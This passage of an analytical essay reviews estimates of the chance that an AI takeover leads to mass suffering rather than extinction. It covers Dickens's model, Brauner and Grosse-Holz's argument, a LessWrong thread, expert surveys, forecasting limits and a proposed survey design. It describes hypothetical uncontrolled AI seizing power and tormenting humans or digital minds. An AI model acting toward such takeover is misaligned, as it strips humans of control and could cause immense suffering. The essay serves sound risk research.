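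The ranking was fragile. An early version of the spreadsheet couldn't combine good and bad effects, so it counted only the good ones, and AI safety came out ahead of animal advocacy. The order reversed after Dickens added the bad effects and a fuller account of what advocacy might achieve. He later found that an arithmetic error of several orders of magnitude had made a third option, persuading AI researchers to care about animals, look best of all.

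Shulman also objected to the 40% for biological futures, which assumed galaxies full of living things with no appreciable machine intelligence. Life in the solar system captures far less than a millionth of the Sun's output, so machines that used even a tiny part of the rest would outnumber humans and animals. If he is right, a large part of the model leaves out digital minds and any suffering they might have.

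He also doubted Dickens's assumption that AI developers who cared about tiny minds would make dolorium less likely. Someone who wanted the worst possible world by utilitarian standards could do far more harm if they knew that tiny minds counted, so wider concern for such minds might increase the potential for both good and harm. Yudkowsky has a similar worry about giving an AI a full description of human values.

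Another commenter pointed out that the far-future sheet assigned no probability to extinction, although even a small annual risk adds up. At an annual risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of surviving 100,000 years is about 1 in 22,000. Dickens answered that the risk should fall as civilization spreads to other planets, and that extinction matters less if some other benevolent species survives. Because the sheet leaves out extinction, it can't be used to calculate a ratio of suffering to extinction.

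One critic thought it was a mistake to express human intuitions as neat statistical distributions, and saw no advantage over an ordinary expected value calculation that readers could accept or reject. Dickens thought people relied too little on explicit models, but when someone asked about the risks of his own model, he said that "people might take the model more seriously than it ought to be taken".

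### Which agents would cause the suffering

Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, asked whether it would be good for humanity to survive and settle space. They argue that powerful future agents will probably care about things that people today value or are neutral towards, and are very unlikely to value exactly what people today find bad, so if those agents can shape the world as they like, the average future should be good.

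Like Gloor's argument about very good outcomes, this one applies to agents who pursue what they value. It applies less to harm that agents don't care about, which Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept can be enormous, as in factory farming.

Their most relevant claim is that most of the expected disvalue in the future plausibly comes from futures under "indifferent or malicious agents". They use it to answer the suggestion that humanity should survive first and let wiser descendants decide whether to settle space. Descendants wise enough to decide well would probably not create the worst futures anyway, and the agents who would create such futures would not decide against settling space.

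Suppose, with invented numbers, that well-meaning agents control 90 futures out of 100 and cause 1 unit of suffering in each, while bad agents control the other 10 and cause 100 units in each. Bad agents then cause 1,000 of the 1,090 units, or 92%. Leaving the decision to the well-meaning agents can prevent at most the other 8%.

The same share is compatible with bad agents being very rare. If they controlled only one future in 1,000 but caused 10,000 units of suffering in it, against an average of one unit in each of the others, they would still account for about 91% of the total. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore don't support any particular probability of mass suffering. Their category also includes cruel or indifferent humans, not only AIs. They say that an uncontrolled AI might settle space after human extinction, and that this may be worse in expectation than if humans or their descendants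 did so. Stafforini disagrees because he thinks such an AI would probably cause no suffering.

They also built a numerical model that extrapolates from the humans and animals alive now. If they weight each animal by its number of neurons, settling space is good overall in the model, because happy humans dominate the total. If they use the square root of that number, it is bad overall, because suffering wild animals dominate. An animal with a millionth of a human's neurons counts as a millionth of a human under the first rule and a thousandth under the second. They had low confidence in several other assumptions, any of which could reverse the result again.

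Neither the philosopher William MacAskill nor 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, appears to have published a probability of mass suffering after an AI takeover. *Beyond Existential Risk*, from Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill works, examines a view it calls Dichotomy, on which the future is almost certain to be worth either close to nothing or some specific very large amount. On that view, the chance of a future much worse than nothing must be tiny. The paper discusses Dichotomy as a defence of giving priority to existential risk and does not estimate how likely terrible futures are.

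### What surveys ask

Dickens based his probability of extinction from AI on a survey of experts. Their median answer was 5%, but he thought this was too optimistic and intended to use a higher figure. A commenter compared relying on the survey to counting vegetarians to find out whether chickens have moral value. The comparison is a little unfair because AI experts presumably know something about AI, but they may know very little about what an AI would do with the world after taking over, and even less about whether digital minds can suffer.

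A LessWrong user asked for estimates of this probability in a thread called *Seeking Estimates for P(Hell)*. One participant thought it "very, very unlikely" that an AI would torture humans, since other methods would achieve most goals more effectively. Another agreed that torture was an unlikely means, but worried that an AI might torture people as an end in itself if it carried out coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea of doing what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. That participant put the chance of torture as an end in itself at more than one in a million, because most people's morality might be very different from that of the forum's users. A third replied that this difference would matter only if it survived the extrapolation, in which believers might, for example, learn that there are no gods.

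The one-in-a-million figure is only a lower bound, and it isn't an estimate for a takeover, because the AI in question would be doing what its designers intended.

Larger surveys ask about extinction or loss of control. A 2026 survey asked AI safety leaders for the probability of "extinction or permanent human disempowerment" before 2100. The median was 25%, but the mean was 34.1% because some respondents gave numbers much higher than 25%.

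The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. It asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In a variant of the question, it asked about the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control advanced AI, which is closer to a takeover. The median answer to that variant was 10%. It also asked respondents to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of AI, from extremely good to extremely bad.

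In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a prediction tournament for subject experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on shorter-term questions). The institute counted a fall in the human population below 5,000 as extinction. It also asked about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Survey | Event | Median answer | Where tormented survivors would count |
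| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | As disempowered, along with contented survivors |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% | The same, if the respondent thinks their fate similarly severe |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI's long-run effect is "extremely bad", with extinction as the example | 5% | In the same category as extinction |
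| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% for experts, 0.38% for superforecasters | Nowhere, unless fewer than 5,000 people remain |

Under the definitions in the last row, an AI that kept seven billion people in agony would not have caused extinction, and would have caused a catastrophe only if enough of them died. If it killed everyone except 4,000 prisoners, the event would count as extinction whether it treated them well or tortured them. Both this tournament and the AI Impacts survey are several years old, and respondents today might answer differently.

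The 2026 survey sets only an upper limit on the probability of an AI takeover that leads to mass suffering. A permanent takeover before 2100 would disempower humans or kill them all, so a respondent who gives 25% to the combined outcome could consistently give anything from zero to 25% to a takeover that also leads to mass suffering.

No question that separates mass suffering from extinction after a takeover turned up on Metaculus, which combines many people's forecasts, or on Manifold, a play-money prediction market. Prediction markets are poorly suited to such a question because people who correctly bet on mass suffering would get little benefit from their winnings, and those who bet against it might wait decades for a result.

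### How far to trust the numbers

Few people have published these estimates, and they read and comment on each other's work. Sentience Institute's *The Future Might Not Be So Great* acknowledges Baumann, Brauner, Dickens, DiGiovanni and Wildeford. Dickens thanked Jacy Anthis, whose list of beliefs draws on those of Tomasik and Stafforini. These exchanges improve the arguments, but they also make agreement within the group weaker evidence than agreement between strangers. Gloor, for example, moved his ratio for very good futures towards other people's more optimistic views, so counting his estimate and theirs separately would count some of the same opinion twice.

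Stafforini, at least, avoided this by recording his answers before he looked at Tomasik's.

Estimates may also reflect the moral views of the people who make them. Tomasik gives suffering far more weight than Stafforini does, and expects much more of it. People who work on preventing suffering will think of more ways it could happen. Part of the link comes from definitions, such as Tomasik's broad idea of what can suffer. The square root in Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model is a moral judgment that changes the sign of the result.

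Very small probabilities are hard to judge even when nobody has a stake in them, and few people have any feeling for the difference between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 30,000. One commenter on the sign-flip bug at OpenAI cut an estimate tenfold after reading a single argument, and Dickens did the same just as quickly. Christiano's probabilities were far larger, but he still asked readers to treat them as having half a significant figure. Tomasik said most of his own estimates were quick intuitive guesses.

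Experience can do little to correct the estimates. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of mass suffering after a takeover at 1% and another puts it at 0.01%. As long as there is no takeover, neither gains credibility over the other. If there is a takeover and mass suffering doesn't follow, the odds shift towards the second forecaster by a factor of only about 1.01. Only mass suffering would clearly favour one of them, shifting the odds towards the first by a factor of 100. Superforecasters have a track record on questions that resolve within months or a few years, but nobody has one on the outcomes of an AI takeover.

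A further worry comes from work on longtermism, the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on how their actions affect the very long-run future. Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* examines the objection that such effects may be nearly impossible to predict. In his two simple models, making a predictable difference gets harder the further ahead one looks. Estimates of s-risks face a similar difficulty because they depend on claims about the far future, for example that an AI will keep its goals for millions of years, or that a suffering worker will still be useful after every other technology has changed.

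Gloor's remark that nobody had assigned probabilities to the outcomes on his map "in any principled way" therefore still seems right. The models make their authors' assumptions explicit, but the inputs are guesses, and the survey questions are about something else.

One response is to give imprecise credences, ranges of probability that include every value the evidence allows. Someone might put the chance of mass suffering given takeover between 0.01% and 10% (invented figures). If extinction has a 25% chance, it is between 2.5 and 2,500 times as likely as mass suffering. Extinction is more likely throughout that range, so the ranking doesn't depend on choosing an exact figure that nobody can justify. But if the chance of extinction is also uncertain, say from 10% to 95%, the ratio runs from 1 to 9,500, and the two outcomes could be equally likely.

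A range also shows when a decision depends on false precision. For example, someone who weighs an s-risk against the happy lives that extinction would prevent could reach opposite conclusions at the two ends of the 0.01–10% range.

The philosopher Adam Elga argued against such ranges. Suppose someone thinks a claim is between 10% and 80% likely, and a bookmaker offers two bets. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Each bet looks good at one end of the range and bad at the other, so the person may refuse both, even though taking both guarantees a $5 profit. Defenders of ranges can answer that a sensible person would treat the two bets as a package, but they need a rule for which decisions belong together.

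The limits of a range are also hard to justify, since 0.01% is no easier to defend as a lower limit than 1% is as a best guess. For estimates this uncertain, it still seems better to give a range along with the best guess, because a reader who sees only "1%" can't tell whether its author would have found 0.1% just as plausible.

### A question that would give comparable answers

A better survey would fix the condition, separate humans from digital minds, and let extinction and suffering overlap. It could ask respondents to write down their answers before seeing anyone else's, and to give a lowest and highest reasonable value for each probability as well as a best guess. The wording might be:

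A survey could ask respondents to suppose that before 2100, AI systems acting against their developers' intentions gain effectively all power, and no group of humans controls them. It would count a scanned copy of a person as a digital mind, and define "torment" as severe suffering that the victim can't escape and that is worse for the victim than death. Respondents would then answer six questions: (1) How likely is it that no living human remains 300 years after the takeover? (2) How likely is it that, during those 300 years, at least a million living humans endure a year or more of torment? (3) How likely is it that digital minds can suffer at all? (4) If they can, how likely is it that more than $10^{15}$ of them ever endure torment because of what these AI systems do? (5) In what share of the cases in questions 2 and 4 does an AI want the torment for its own sake or as punishment? (6)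 How many happy lives would it take to outweigh one life of torment?

The thresholds are arbitrary, but they are the same for everyone. The threshold of a million people is low enough to include zoos and prisons that fall far short of an s-risk. The threshold of $10^{15}$ digital minds is over 100,000 times the number of people alive now. It would meet Baumann's requirement that suffering exceed present levels by several orders of magnitude if the minds' torment is at least as bad as what humans and animals suffer today. Question 6, which is not about probability, is included to show whether people who care more about suffering also expect more of it.

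Suppose one respondent answers 30%, 1%, 40% and 10% to the first four questions. The chance of mass digital torment is then 0.4 × 0.1, or 4%, and extinction is 7.5 times as likely. A second respondent gives the same answers except for 90% on question 3, which raises the chance of digital torment to 9% and lowers the ratio to 3.3. The two differ only about consciousness, although their estimates could look like a disagreement about the danger of AI.

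Asking respondents for ranges instead of single numbers would show how unsure each one is. If the first respondent's answer to question 4 could reasonably be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%, the chance of digital torment runs from 0.04% to 8%, and extinction is between 3.75 and 750 times as likely as digital torment. That respondent's uncertainty might be larger than the difference between the two respondents' answers. Asking the same questions of people who have worked on s-risks and forecasters who haven't would show how much the answers depend on who gives them.
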